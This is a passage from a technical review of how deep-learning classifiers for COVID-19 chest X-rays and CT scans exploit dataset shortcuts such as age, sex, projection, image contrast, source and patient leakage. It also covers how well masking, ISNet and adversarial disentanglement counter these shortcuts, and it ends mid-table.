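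Ben Ahmed's team avoided the Kermany images of toddlers, but this was not enough to stop their networks from failing on images from unfamiliar sources. The team did not run a matching experiment with the toddlers included, so we don't know how much worse the failure would have been.

The closest thing to a direct observation of a network using age comes from *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Pfeuffer, Baum et al., 2023). The team built a pneumonia classifier with radiologists and lung specialists, who inspected maps of the image regions that influenced its answers. The maps highlighted growth areas in the shoulders, which led the doctors to discover that the controls were all children from the Kermany set. Adult shoulders have no such growth areas, so this is good evidence that the network had found a sign of age, though it doesn't show how much the network's accuracy depended on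 that sign.

A child's anatomy can also mislead a network trained only on adults. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (October 2025) trained networks on four adult datasets to detect an enlarged heart, then tested them on healthy children. Below the age of 11, younger children triggered more false alarms, whichever dataset the networks were trained on. Matching the contrast of the children's images to the adults' did not solve the problem, which suggests that the networks were responding to anatomy.

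### Age, sex and weight in adults

Age can be a shortcut among adults too, because networks estimate it well. In *Using Deep Neural Networks for Predicting Age and Sex*, a 2021 study of 47,060 healthy adults, the network's age estimates were off by an average of 2.1 years, and it identified sex with an AUC above 0.99. A network can therefore use age as a cue when the infected patients are somewhat older than the controls, though the cue is much weaker than when the controls are toddlers.

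Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, tested whether a diagnostic network would use such a cue. They studied heart failure and pneumonia, not COVID-19. Their main group was 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at a Michigan hospital. At least two clinicians had reviewed each patient's chart and images to determine the diagnosis. The team also used the large MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert collections.

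They began by training networks to predict the patients' characteristics. The table gives the AUC for each.

| Characteristic | Michigan | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older than about 60 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Female | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 0.91 | – | – |
| Pacemaker | 0.97 | – | – |
| Black | 0.66 | – | – |
| Insured through Medicaid | – | 0.70 | – |
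| Married | – | 0.65 | – |

The paper's summary gives an AUC above 0.90 for age, but this holds only for the two large collections. The Michigan networks were trained on fewer than 1,000 patients, which may explain their lower figure. Insurance and marital status don't show on an X-ray, so Jabbour and colleagues suspected that the network was inferring them partly from age. They found that a patient's age alone predicted insurance with the same AUC of 0.70.

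Next, they selected training patients so that one characteristic matched the diagnosis perfectly. For sex, for example, every training patient with heart failure was of one sex and every one without it was of the other. The 111 test patients had no such pattern. The team then measured how well the network's output ranked the test patients by heart failure, which it had been trained to detect, and how well it ranked them by the matching characteristic.

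| Characteristic matched to heart failure in training | AUC for heart failure | AUC for the characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Sex | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Body mass index | 0.55 | 0.81 |

In each case, the score meant to detect heart failure predicted the characteristic better than it predicted heart failure. The individual figures are imprecise because they come from 111 patients. The effect also appeared in the larger collections, where the team used pneumonia as the diagnosis and 1,000 test patients. When patients' sex matched their pneumonia status in training, the AUC for pneumonia was 0.53 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.63 in CheXpert. Networks trained on similar numbers of patients without the match reached 0.78 and 0.82.

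Jabbour and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect match is an extreme case, but the Kermany controls created one for age. Jabbour and colleagues also point out that using a patient's age is not always a mistake. Older adults are at greater risk of pneumonia almost everywhere, so a model that uses age may also do better in a new hospital. The link between being over five and having COVID-19, however, existed only because of how researchers had combined the data.

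To counter the shortcut, the team first trained the whole network to detect pneumonia, a second diagnosis whose data didn't have the misleading pattern, and then retrained only the final layer on heart failure. With age as the matched characteristic, this raised the AUC for heart failure from 0.66 to 0.84. With sex, the AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.73, but the output still identified sex with an AUC of 0.84. The method therefore weakened the shortcut without removing it, and it needs a related diagnosis for which better-balanced data exist.

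One objection to these experiments is that creating the match meant choosing different patients for training. Jabbour and colleagues therefore ran another version that kept the same patients and changed only the image processing. They blurred every X-ray very slightly, using one of two strengths. A network could tell the two strengths apart with an AUC of 0.98 in the easiest pairing. When the blur matched the diagnosis in training, the AUC for heart failure was 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, compared with 0.82 when it did not.

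### Posture, projection and the hospital's font

Projection is linked to severity because patients too ill to stand usually get AP images, often in bed. Infection control can also lead to AP images, since a portable unit brought to an isolation room usually takes them even if the patient could have walked to the X-ray department. Roberts and colleagues warned that algorithms might associate severe disease with the projection instead of with anything in the lungs.

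The strength of this cue depends on the dataset. In the Spanish pairing that DeGrave's team studied, 58% of the positives but only 5% of the negatives were AP, so a model using only projection would have an AUC of 0.5 + (0.58 − 0.05)/2, or about 0.77. In their other dataset, AP images were more common among the negatives, and the same rule would have an AUC of 0.43. Ben Ahmed's team included both projections in both classes, which prevents projection from predicting the class perfectly, but a model can still use it as a cue if the proportions differ.

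The most often repeated example about posture comes from Derek Driggs, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge who co-wrote the Roberts review. He told MIT Technology Review that his group had trained a model on a mix of scans of patients lying down and standing up. Because the patients lying down were more likely to be seriously ill, the model learned to predict serious COVID-19 from position. These scans must have been X-rays, since patients normally lie down for a chest CT. The article also reports that some models picked up the font that certain hospitals used to label their scans, so fonts from hospitals with more serious cases became predictors of COVID-19 risk.

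The article names no model or dataset, gives no figures and cites no paper for either story. The preprint of the review contains the general warning about projection but describes neither experiment. Neither story has a known published source, although one may exist among the Cambridge group's other papers. Until someone finds one, both stories are best treated as a researcher's recollection reported by a journalist.

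Both are plausible, though. DeGrave's team had already sharply changed a network's output by swapping laterality tokens and by moving a patient's shoulders in the image, and a font is the same kind of cue as a token. But that network detected COVID-19, whereas Driggs was describing a model that predicted how ill a patient would become.

Within one hospital, patients X-rayed lying down tend to be more severely ill, so a model that uses posture may predict severity fairly well. But the prediction is of little use, because it only repeats a judgement staff made when they X-rayed the patient in bed. It could also be wrong in a hospital that takes bedside X-rays of everyone with suspected COVID-19, including mild cases.

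### Contrast and sharpness

X-rays also differ in contrast and sharpness, depending on the machine, the manufacturer's processing software and the radiographer's settings. These differences are harder to remove than a token because they also affect how the lungs look, and because a disease like COVID-19 appears as a change in contrast and fine detail. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) therefore call them intrinsic shortcuts in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. They developed a way to look for these shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it.

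Their tool is a network they call a shortcut detective. To make one, they took 46,894 X-rays labelled as having no finding from MIMIC-CXR and randomly split them into two halves. They altered the sharpness of one half and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Since no image had a recorded finding and the split was random, the alteration was the only systematic difference the network could learn. They made a second kind of detective in the same way by altering contrast.

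A detection model was then given two tests, both using X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Detroit. The X-rays included 8,733 COVID-19 images and 16,584 negatives from the same hospitals and months, labelled by RT-PCR.

1. On the original images, the detective had to be unable to separate the patients with COVID-19 from the others, with an AUC close to 0.5. This checked that it was not responding to the disease.
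2. After the team altered the sharpness or contrast of one class, the detective had to separate the classes almost perfectly. The AUC should be near 1 if they had altered the positives, and near 0 if they had altered the negatives.

Detectives built on five network designs passed. Their AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.56 on the first exam and were 1.00 or 0.00, to two decimal places, on the second. The team called these detectives certified and ran them on other COVID-19 datasets. They also trained two ordinary diagnostic models, one on COVIDx and one on the Henry Ford images, to see how well each worked elsewhere. The table gives the AUCs, and its first two numeric columns are for the DenseNet-121 detectives.

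| Test images | Sharpness detective | Contrast detective | Diagnostic model trained on COVIDx | Diagnostic model trained on Henry Ford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.00 (internal) | – |
| Henry Ford | 0.56 | 0.48 | – | 0.78 (internal) |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| BIMCV | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| MIDRC, a public US collection | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

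The sharpness detective was never trained on COVID-19 labels, yet it ranked COVIDx positives above negatives with an AUC of 0.84. The two classes therefore differed in sharpness and contrast, and a diagnostic model could have scored well above chance using either. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of COVIDx downloaded in December 2022, which had about 30,000 training images, so the problem remained after years of growth in the dataset.

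The COVIDx patients may have been sicker than those in Detroit, and severe opacity might itself change an image's contrast enough to trigger a detector. The first test makes this less likely but can't rule it out, because it covered only the range of illness seen at Henry Ford.

Zhang and colleagues slightly overstated their findings when they concluded that the Wisconsin, BIMCV and MIDRC datasets had no such shortcuts. By their own criterion, an AUC significantly different from 0.5 indicates a shortcut, and in each of these datasets at least one detective's 95% confidence interval excludes 0.5. For contrast in BIMCV, the interval runs from 0.55 to 0.57. The differences are small, though, and a model would gain little from them.

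A good result also applies only to the combination of images tested. Zhang's team took both the positives and the negatives from BIMCV. DeGrave's and Ben Ahmed's teams saw a large drop in performance on outside images after pairing BIMCV positives with PadChest negatives, but no detective was run on that combination. A detective also can't rule out every kind of difference in contrast, because it was trained only on the alteration its makers used, and the second exam used the same alteration.

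The diagnostic model trained on COVIDx fell from a perfect internal score to between 0.57 and 0.61 on other hospitals' images, while the one trained on the Henry Ford images stayed close to its internal score of 0.78. Contrast and sharpness may not explain the whole gap, because the sources of COVIDx differed in many other ways. To isolate their effect, the team would have had to equalise both properties in COVIDx and retrain the model, but they left such corrections to future work.

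They also ran the detectives on 1,000 real X-rays from MIMIC-CXR mixed with 943 artificial ones from RoentGen, a program that generates chest X-rays from text descriptions. RoentGen was trained on MIMIC-CXR and its images look convincing, but the contrast detective separated them from the real ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.05. A developer who adds artificial images to only one class could therefore create a new shortcut.

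## Does cutting out the lungs or standardising the image remove the problem?

Neither step removes the problem. Blacking out everything except the lungs removes printed markers, shoulders and image borders, and equalising brightness removes some differences in contrast, but networks can still identify the source of an X-ray from what remains. On images from new hospitals, networks trained on masked lungs did only modestly better than those trained on whole images, and some did no better. Reported gains were larger for two methods that change the training itself, but the tests leave doubts about those gains.

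### How the repair works

Lung masking uses two networks. The first, usually a design called U-Net, estimates whether each pixel belongs to the lungs. Developers train it on X-rays with known lung outlines, then turn its output into a mask that is 1 inside the lungs and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the X-ray by the mask makes everything outside the lungs black. Developers then train the second network, the classifier, on the masked X-rays. Some teams also crop the image to the lungs and enlarge it to a fixed size.

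Histogram equalisation replaces each pixel's brightness with its rank. A pixel that is at least as bright as 80% of the image gets the value 0.8, whatever its original value. Because only the order of the pixels from dark to bright matters, equalisation undoes any brightness curve that a hospital's software applied to the whole image, as long as the curve did not change that order.

The order of the two steps matters, because equalising the whole picture before cutting out the lungs leaves a trace of any black border in the brightness of the lungs. The border adds dark pixels, which raises the rank of everything brighter. If the border fills a fifth of the picture, lung tissue that would have had the value 0.30 gets 0.44.

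### What survives inside the lungs

Equalisation does not remove noise, sharpness or the blocky patterns of image compression, because these depend on how neighbouring pixels differ. Masking doesn't remove them either, because they appear in the lungs as well as the background. Zhang and colleagues found that the two classes in COVIDx differ in sharpness as well as contrast.

A lung mask also shows the outline of the lungs, and the proportions of that outline vary even after resizing, depending on the patient's age, the projection and how deeply the patient breathed in.

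The lung outline can be wrong. Bassi and Attux (2022), in *Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays*, trained a U-Net whose masks overlapped their reference masks by 86% (the shared area divided by the combined area). Most of its mistakes were in the stomach's air bubble, which it sometimes included, and in the part of the lung behind the heart, which the reference masks left out. If such errors are more common in one source, the shape of the mask also helps identify that source. Dense disease can also hide the edge of a lung, and if the mask then leaves out the diseased part, it removes the sign the classifier needs.

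Dack and Dai blacked out everything except the heart, the lungs and the large vessels nearby. Their network still identified the source collection for 98.96% of the images, almost the same score as on the cropped ones.

Trivedi, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification*, ran a similar test on the five collections that made up COVIDx. They passed each X-ray through pretrained networks and fitted a simple classifier to each network's output to identify the collection. The average AUC was 0.89 to 0.95 for whole images, depending on the network, and 0.71 to 0.84 after masking and equalisation. For a classifier given only the number of pixels at each brightness, the AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.57, close to guessing, so the two steps had removed most of the information in overall brightness. The networks must have been using mainly other properties,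 such as texture and shape.

### The same networks with and without a mask

Dhont and colleagues used whole images in their experiment with exchanged sources. In a further experiment, they trained the same four network designs on the lungs alone, after equalising the brightness of every image. The table gives precision and recall for networks trained on COVIDxB8, in which source and diagnosis coincide, and tested on either held-out COVIDxB8 images or BIMCV.

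| Network | COVIDxB8, whole image | COVIDxB8, lungs only | BIMCV, whole image | BIMCV, lungs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.98 / 0.85 | 0.97 / 0.80 | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.61 / 0.43 |
| ResNet50 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.97 / 0.87 | 0.61 / 0.48 | 0.63 / 0.64 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.98 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.80 | 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.61 / 0.51 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.95 / 0.86 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.63 / 0.71 |

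Dhont's team concluded that masking had not changed performance. This is true of the internal test, where precision stayed at 0.95 or higher. On BIMCV, however, accuracy calculated from the table rose slightly, from 55–59% to 58–65%. InceptionV3 gained nothing, while DenseNet201 gained seven percentage points. Networks trained on masked BIMCV images reached only 65–68% on the same test, so DenseNet201 came close to the highest accuracy these images seem to allow.

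The large gap between internal and external scores remained. Dhont's team attributed it to differences in overall pixel values, such as contrast and noise, because the mask had removed text and symbols outside the lungs. But the mask kept the shape of the lungs, so the experiment can't show that pixel values alone caused the gap. The team also didn't report repeating the exchange of sources with masked images, which would have shown whether the networks' predictions still depended on the source.

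Masking also helped networks trained on BIMCV, where both classes came from one databank. In tests on COVIDxB8, masking raised precision for three of the four networks and changed recall little. VGG19 improved most, with precision rising from 0.58 to 0.68.

### Can a classifier still tell the source?

Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, compared whole and masked images for diagnosing the patient and for identifying the image's source. They assembled 2,678 X-rays from eight sources, in three classes: normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. To outline the lungs, they trained a U-Net on X-rays with existing masks, used it to outline the rest, redrew the bad results by hand and retrained it, repeating this until they were satisfied. They then trained VGG16, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3 on each version of the images.

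| Task | F1, whole images | F1, lungs only |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising COVID-19 (best network) | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Recognising other pneumonia (best network) | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Naming the source (average of Cohen's collection and RSNA) | 0.93 | 0.78 |

Masking made the source harder to recognise, but not equally for every source. For RSNA images alone, F1 was still 0.91. Most of the normal images came from RSNA and most of the COVID-19 images from Cohen's collection, so a network that could recognise RSNA could still rule out COVID-19 for most patients without looking for disease. (The paper's discussion says that segmentation "does remedy the issue entirely". Its abstract and figures say the opposite, so a "not" has presumably gone missing.)

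Teixeira and colleagues then trained their masked networks on COVID-19 images from Cohen's collection and tested them on COVID-19 images from other collections, then did the reverse. The average F1 was 0.74 and the AUC was 0.9, which they took as evidence that the networks were identifying COVID-19 and not the source. But both the training and test sets included RSNA images as negatives, so a network that had learned to recognise RSNA images could score well on COVID-19 images from any other source. The team acknowledged that the shared source left some bias. They also ran this test only on masked images, so it doesn't show what masking contributed.

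### Does masking help in a new hospital?

To test this, Bassi and Attux trained two networks to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs. One was an ordinary DenseNet201, and the other placed a U-Net in front of the same design to black out the background. The COVID-19 training images came from Cohen's collection, while the pneumonia images and most of the normal images came from the NIH archive. For both networks, they left out images of children and equalised the brightness.

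For the external test, Bassi and Attux used 50 COVID-19 images from Hannover Medical School, which they had held back from Cohen's collection, and 50 pneumonia and 50 normal images from CheXpert. The masked network classified 118 of the 150 images correctly (78.7%), with an AUC of 0.917. The ordinary network classified 111 correctly (74.0%), with an AUC of 0.906. Bassi and Attux concluded that segmentation improves generalisation.

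A difference of seven images is weak evidence that masking helps. The reported 95% intervals for accuracy, 69.5% to 82.6% with masking and 64.6% to 78.6% without, overlap for most of their length. The masked network correctly identified four more COVID-19 patients and eight more pneumonias, but five fewer normal images. It also had an extra normalisation step, so the mask may not account for the whole difference.

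The test's COVID-19 images all came from Hannover and the others all came from CheXpert, a flaw it shares with many training sets of 2020. If Hannover's X-rays resembled the rest of Cohen's collection more than CheXpert's did, recognising the source would have raised both scores. Bassi and Attux also used other images from Hannover and CheXpert to choose which version of each network to keep, which tuned their choices to the test's two sources.

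### Why the verdicts differ

Researchers disagree partly because they judge these fixes differently. Teixeira and colleagues gave much weight to heat maps of the regions that influenced the networks' predictions, and combined the maps from every test image instead of picking a few examples. On whole images, the maps often highlighted the upper corners, where annotations usually are, while on masked images they highlighted the lungs. This is good evidence that the networks trained on whole images used shortcuts, but much weaker evidence that masking solved the problem, because it had left almost nothing except the lungs to highlight.

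Bassi and Attux also compared heat maps with radiologists' severity scores for parts of the lung. They found that the two largely agreed and that the network became more confident as one patient's disease progressed. Their published comparison covers three X-rays of a single man, all from the training set.

A drop in the internal score is also ambiguous. Bassi and Attux cite a study by Rahman and colleagues in which masking lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on held-out images from the training sources. They suggest that the mask removed a shortcut, which would lower an internal score and raise an external one. But masking could also lower the score by removing useful information. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) compared tight and loose masks on the general task of recognising several chest abnormalities. Tight masks consistently reduced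 performance, while loose masks, which kept some of the area around the lungs, reduced it less. The paper concludes that the right mask depends on whether the software is meant to identify particular abnormalities or to screen for normal X-rays.

*Are Data Augmentation and Segmentation Always Necessary?* (2026) repeats the comparison for COVID-19. A network trained on whole X-rays classified the COVID-19 images correctly, although its heat maps highlighted areas outside the lungs. Segmentation lowered both the accuracy and the false positive rate, and the paper recommends segmented images because they produced fewer false positives. But if both versions were tested on the same patients, lower accuracy with fewer false positives means that the segmented version missed more infected people, which could outweigh the benefit in a screening tool.

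External scores are more relevant to hospitals, and the reported effect of masking on them ranges from none to a moderate gain. Trivedi and colleagues offer the clearest comparison, because their external test took all three classes from one Chinese consortium, CC-CCII, which supplied more than 31,000 X-rays. Masking and equalisation together raised the average AUC by 0.03 to 0.10, depending on the network, but the best result was only 0.67.

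### Penalising attention to the background

Masking requires running a U-Net on every X-ray the software analyses. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, instead used the masks only in training, to teach a classifier to ignore the background of a whole image. They call it ISNet (Implicit Segmentation Neural Network).

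The method depends on layer-wise relevance propagation, a way of tracing a network's output back to individual pixels. Starting from the score for one class, each unit in the network passes its share of the score, called relevance, back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the signal from unit j, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to unit k, and zₖ is the total input to k. If unit j supplied 60% of that input, it gets 60% of k's relevance. (In practice, a small constant added to zₖ keeps the division stable.) At the end, every pixel has a relevance, which is positive if the pixel raised the score and negative if it lowered it.

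ISNet adds a penalty for relevance outside the lungs:

L = (1 − P) × L_class + P × L_map

L_class is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, and P sets the balance between L_class and L_map. The main part of L_map takes the absolute value of the relevance, divides it by the average for the lung pixels, and combines the background values into a single score, r. With the usual settings, the penalty is log(1 + r), which is zero when the background has no influence and about 0.69 when the background score equals the lung average (r = 1). A second part keeps relevance in the lungs within a normal range, so that the network can't reduce the penalty by producing an empty map.

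The program makes a relevance map for every class, not just the predicted one. The network could predict COVID-19 by using a marker in the corner as evidence against normal lungs and pneumonia, and that relevance would not appear on the COVID-19 map.

Bassi and colleagues first tested ISNet with an artificial shortcut. They drew a triangle, circle or square in the background of each training image to match its class. An ordinary DenseNet121 had an average F1 of 0.775 on COVID-19 test images with matching shapes, 0.434 on images without shapes and 0.195 when the shapes matched the wrong class. The background shortcut did not affect ISNet, which scored 0.775 in all three cases, or a U-Net followed by the same classifier, which stayed at about 0.62.

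They then removed the shapes and tested the networks on 3,180 X-rays from new sources, of which 1,515 showed COVID-19.

| Network | Average F1 | COVID-19 patients' images recognised | Other images called COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DenseNet121 | 0.546 | 1,390 of 1,515 | 751 of 1,665 |
| U-Net, then DenseNet121 | 0.645 | 1,271 of 1,515 | 485 of 1,665 |
| ISNet | 0.773 | 1,266 of 1,515 | 7 of 1,665 |

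ISNet detected almost the same number of COVID-19 images as the masked network, but with very few false positives. Bassi and colleagues suggest that the masked network had learned from the outline of the lungs, which becomes obvious when the background is blacked out. ISNet also does not need the U-Net after training, which makes it at least 70% faster.

Seven false alarms among 1,665 images is suspiciously few, though, because 1,295 of those images showed other pneumonias, which can look similar to COVID-19. ISNet's AUC for COVID-19 was 0.976, compared with 0.78 for Zhang's Henry Ford model, whose two classes came from the same hospitals. In the ISNet study, no collection supplied both COVID-19 images and controls, so the classes in the external test came from different places, as they had in training. The penalty does not discourage a network from using contrast or texture inside the lungs.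 If those differed between the classes in the same direction in the new sources as in training, they would have raised the score.

*Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), a follow-up, says that the network works correctly on data from new sources because it has learned to ignore the background. The experiments with shapes support the claim that it ignores the background, but its performance on data from new sources then depends on what it has learned from the lungs.

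### Training the network to hide the source

Feature disentanglement, a form of adversarial training, can be used without assuming where a shortcut lies. Robinson, Trivedi and colleagues proposed it for COVID-19 X-rays in a 2021 preprint, *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification*, and Trivedi and colleagues published the journal version in 2022.

The team started with three networks that others had already trained, one on older chest X-rays, one on photographs and COVID-Net itself, and left them unchanged. For each X-ray, a small new network condensed their output to 64 numbers. One classifier predicted the diagnosis from those numbers and another predicted the source. Training adjusted the new network to lower

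E = L_class − λ L_source

where the two terms are the penalties for wrong diagnoses and wrong sources. The minus sign rewards the new network for features that confuse the source classifier, while the source classifier itself keeps trying to improve. The weight λ fell from 10 to 1 during training, so hiding the source dominated at first and the diagnosis counted for more later.

The team trained on COVIDx and tested on CC-CCII. The table gives the AUC on CC-CCII, averaged over the three classes.

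| Starting network | Ordinary training | Masked and equalised | Disentangled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older chest X-rays | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Photographs | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| COVID-Net | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Disentanglement alone beat masking and equalisation in every row, improving on ordinary training by 0.08 to 0.13. Combining the repairs helped in the first row but did harm in the last, possibly because masking had removed some signs of disease. Even the best versions were far from useful. With disentanglement, they classified 41% to 49% of the images correctly, averaged over the classes, compared with 33% for guessing.

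It is also unclear how much of the gain came from recognising COVID-19 better, because Trivedi and colleagues didn't report results for each class. All of the normal images in COVIDx and nearly all of the other pneumonia images came from RSNA, so a network could learn to tell those two classes apart without relying on the source. Getting better at that would raise the average even if the network recognised COVID-19 no better than before.

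The evidence that source information had disappeared is also incomplete, because the source classifier probably missed some that was still there. For the network that started from older X-rays, the AUC for identifying the source fell from 0.94 to 0.56, while the AUC for diagnosis on held-out COVIDx images was still 0.90. An average of 0.90 over three classes requires at least 0.70 for COVID-19, even if the other two were perfect. Since 421 of the 449 patients from outside RSNA had COVID-19, any feature that distinguishes COVID-19 patients that well also separates RSNA from the other sources nearly as well.

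### What could work when source and label coincide

Disentanglement can't work where each source supplies only one class, because hiding the source would also hide the diagnosis. Masking and ISNet don't have this limit because they don't need to know the source of an image. They rely on the fact that the signs of COVID-19 are in the lungs, so they can remove a laterality token even if it matches the diagnosis perfectly.

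Cutting out the lungs and standardising the image do not help when the mark that identifies the source is inside the lungs, such as fine texture. A developer could blur or randomise the texture of every image, but Dack and Dai's network still recognised the source after random changes to brightness and texture, and stronger changes might erase the faint haze of early disease. Otherwise, the network needs examples that have the mark without the disease, or the disease without the mark. In the version of COVIDx that Trivedi and colleagues used, these examples were 28 patients with other pneumonias from Cohen's collection, among more than 15,000 patients.

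## Did the CT models fail in the same way?

CT models also did much worse on many images from outside their training sources, and some were trained on collections in which the COVID-19 and non-COVID scans came from different sources. The evidence that they relied on the source is weaker than for X-rays, because the CT studies described below did not swap the sources or alter individual marks. A separate problem, specific to CT, was that some developers split slices at random, which put the same patients in the training and test sets and raised internal scores even where both classes came from the same hospitals.

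### One patient, many slices

A chest CT scan is a stack of images called slices. Some networks process the whole stack as a three-dimensional block. Many others classify one slice at a time, which needs less computer memory and turns a few hundred patients into thousands of training images. For example, *COVID-19 Pneumonia Diagnosis Using a Simple 2D Deep Learning Framework* (Ko, Chung and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that works from a single CT image.

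Some of the X-ray shortcuts matter less for CT. Patients normally lie down for a chest CT, and there is no AP or PA projection to recognise. Hospitals also store CT brightness in Hounsfield units, a fixed density scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000.

CT slices bring a different problem, because the diagnosis applies to the whole patient, and a slice from an infected patient may miss the diseased part of the lung. In *Factors determining generalization in deep learning models for scoring COVID-CT images*, Horry, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) found slices in the public collections that showed mostly heart and very little lung. They warned that a network could learn to separate the classes by the height of the slice in the body. This could happen if a compiler chose the slices that showed the disease most clearly for infected patients but took slices from any height for everyone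 else. They did not measure how often this happened.

### The main early collections

The table gives the size and sources of four widely used collections.

| Collection | Patients | Images | Source of COVID-19 class | Source of other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-CT-Dataset | 216 with COVID-19, 55 or 84 without | 349 and 463 slices | Figures in preprints | Teaching database, journal articles, lung cancer scans, Radiopaedia |
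| SARS-CoV-2 CT-scan dataset | 210 | 4,173 slices | São Paulo hospitals | São Paulo hospitals |
| CC-CCII | 2,742 | 4,178 whole scans | Consortium of six Chinese hospitals | Same consortium |
| COVIDx CT-2A | 4,501 | 194,922 slices | Chinese national repository, Moscow and others | Chinese national repository, COVID-CT-Dataset and others |

COVID-CT-Dataset most resembles Cohen's X-ray collection. Yang, He and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-CT-Dataset*, searched 760 preprints about COVID-19, extracted the figures from the PDF files and read the captions to find CT images of infected patients. The extracted images ranged from 153 to 1,853 pixels in height, whereas hospital scans are usually 512 by 512. Critics told the team that publication had removed the Hounsfield values, reduced the resolution and left only a few slices of each scan. Yang's team asked a radiologist at Tongji Hospital in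 Wuhan about this, who said that an experienced reader could diagnose from a smartphone photo of a scan. Even if people can read degraded images, there is still a risk that one class has lost more quality than the other.

Of the 463 negative images, 202 came from journal articles, 195 from the teaching database MedPix, 36 from LUNA (a set of lung cancer scans), and 30 from Radiopaedia. Since many negatives also came from journal articles, source did not separate the classes as cleanly as in the worst X-ray datasets. But when Horry and colleagues averaged all the images in each class, the corners were black in the average negative and light grey in the average positive, a difference that a network could use to classify images without using the lungs.

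The paper's patient counts are inconsistent. It gives a total of 55 uninfected patients, but the numbers for the four sources add up to 129, and Horry and colleagues give 84. Later users also got the images' origin wrong. *PrepNet* (2022) states that the images were collected at Tongji Hospital, but Yang's team had only consulted the radiologist there.

In the São Paulo collection, both classes came from hospitals in the same city, so the source should be a much poorer guide to the diagnosis. Alshazly, Linse and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-Nets*, describe 4,173 images of 210 people in three classes, or about 20 per person. *PrepNet* reports two images unrelated to chest CT. It also lists 2,168 infected and 768 healthy "patients", which must be numbers of images. Many studies used a smaller version with 1,252 positive and 1,230 negative slices. Horry and colleagues and Mulrenan, Rhode and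 Fischer (2022), in *A Literature Review on the Use of Artificial Intelligence for the Diagnosis*, call these 2,482 "CT scans", which a reader could easily take to mean 2,482 patients.

CC-CCII holds whole scans from a Chinese research consortium. Nguyen, Kay and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning–Based COVID-19 Pneumonia Classification Using Chest CT Images*, count 929 patients with COVID-19, 964 with other pneumonias and 849 with normal lungs. They list the six hospitals but not how many patients of each class came from each one, so readers cannot tell how much hospital-specific marks in the scans would help a network predict the class. Some scans had only 128 by 128 pixels per slice, and some used relative brightness from 0 to 255 instead of a CT density scale.

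Gunraj's team, which had built COVIDNet-CT, started COVIDx CT with scans held by the China National Center for Bioinformation and then added other collections. According to Horry and colleagues, version 2A took positive scans from a Moscow collection and negative ones from COVID-CT-Dataset. This made it a Frankenstein dataset, and Horry's team removed the shared images before using it.

### The calculation for leaked slices

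Suppose a developer assigns each slice to the test set with a probability of 20%, regardless of which patient it came from. A test slice from a patient with k slices has k − 1 siblings. The probability that all of them also land in the test set is 0.2^(k−1), so the probability that at least one is in the training set is

P = 1 − 0.2^(k−1)

| Slices per patient (k) | Test slices with a sibling in training |
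|---|---|
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 96% |
| 5 | 99.8% |
| 20 | More than 99.9999% |

(The formula treats the slices as independent, but fixing the test set at exactly 20% changes the result very little.) If a patient has 20 slices, the São Paulo average, a test slice has about 15 others from the same patient in the training set. Neighbouring slices show nearly the same ribs, vessels and heart, and all of a patient's slices usually carry the same label. A network can therefore classify the test slice by recognising the patient.

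This needs no difference between hospitals. Let s be the share of test slices that the network matches to a patient it knows, and a its accuracy on the rest. Its overall accuracy is then

A = s + (1 − s) × a

If the network matches 90% of the slices and guesses at the rest (a = 0.5), it scores 95% without learning anything about COVID-19, and it would score 50% on new patients.

An internal test would normally expose a network that had memorised its patients, but it can't do so when the data are split by slice, because slices from the same patient can appear in both the training and test sets. Splitting by patient fixes this problem but doesn't address source confounding.

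The risk of leakage also differs between datasets. COVID-CT-Dataset has only 1.6 images per infected patient but between five and nine per uninfected patient, depending on which patient count is right, so a random split would mostly leak images of uninfected patients between the training and test sets. According to Horry and colleagues, its recommended split puts all of a patient's images in the same set, as does the one for COVIDx CT-2A. Leakage therefore can't explain the near-perfect scores on COVIDx CT-2A.

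### Random splits against patient splits

Silva, Luz and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 detection in CT images with deep learning*, measured the effect on the 2,482 São Paulo slices. They trained the same kind of network three ways, each with five rounds of training and testing. First they split the slices at random. Then they kept each patient's slices together in either the training set or the test set, and scored every slice separately. Finally, they kept the patient split but combined the results for all of a patient's slices by vote into one diagnosis.

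| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 98.5% ± 0.4 | 98.6% ± 0.6 | 98.4% ± 0.6 |
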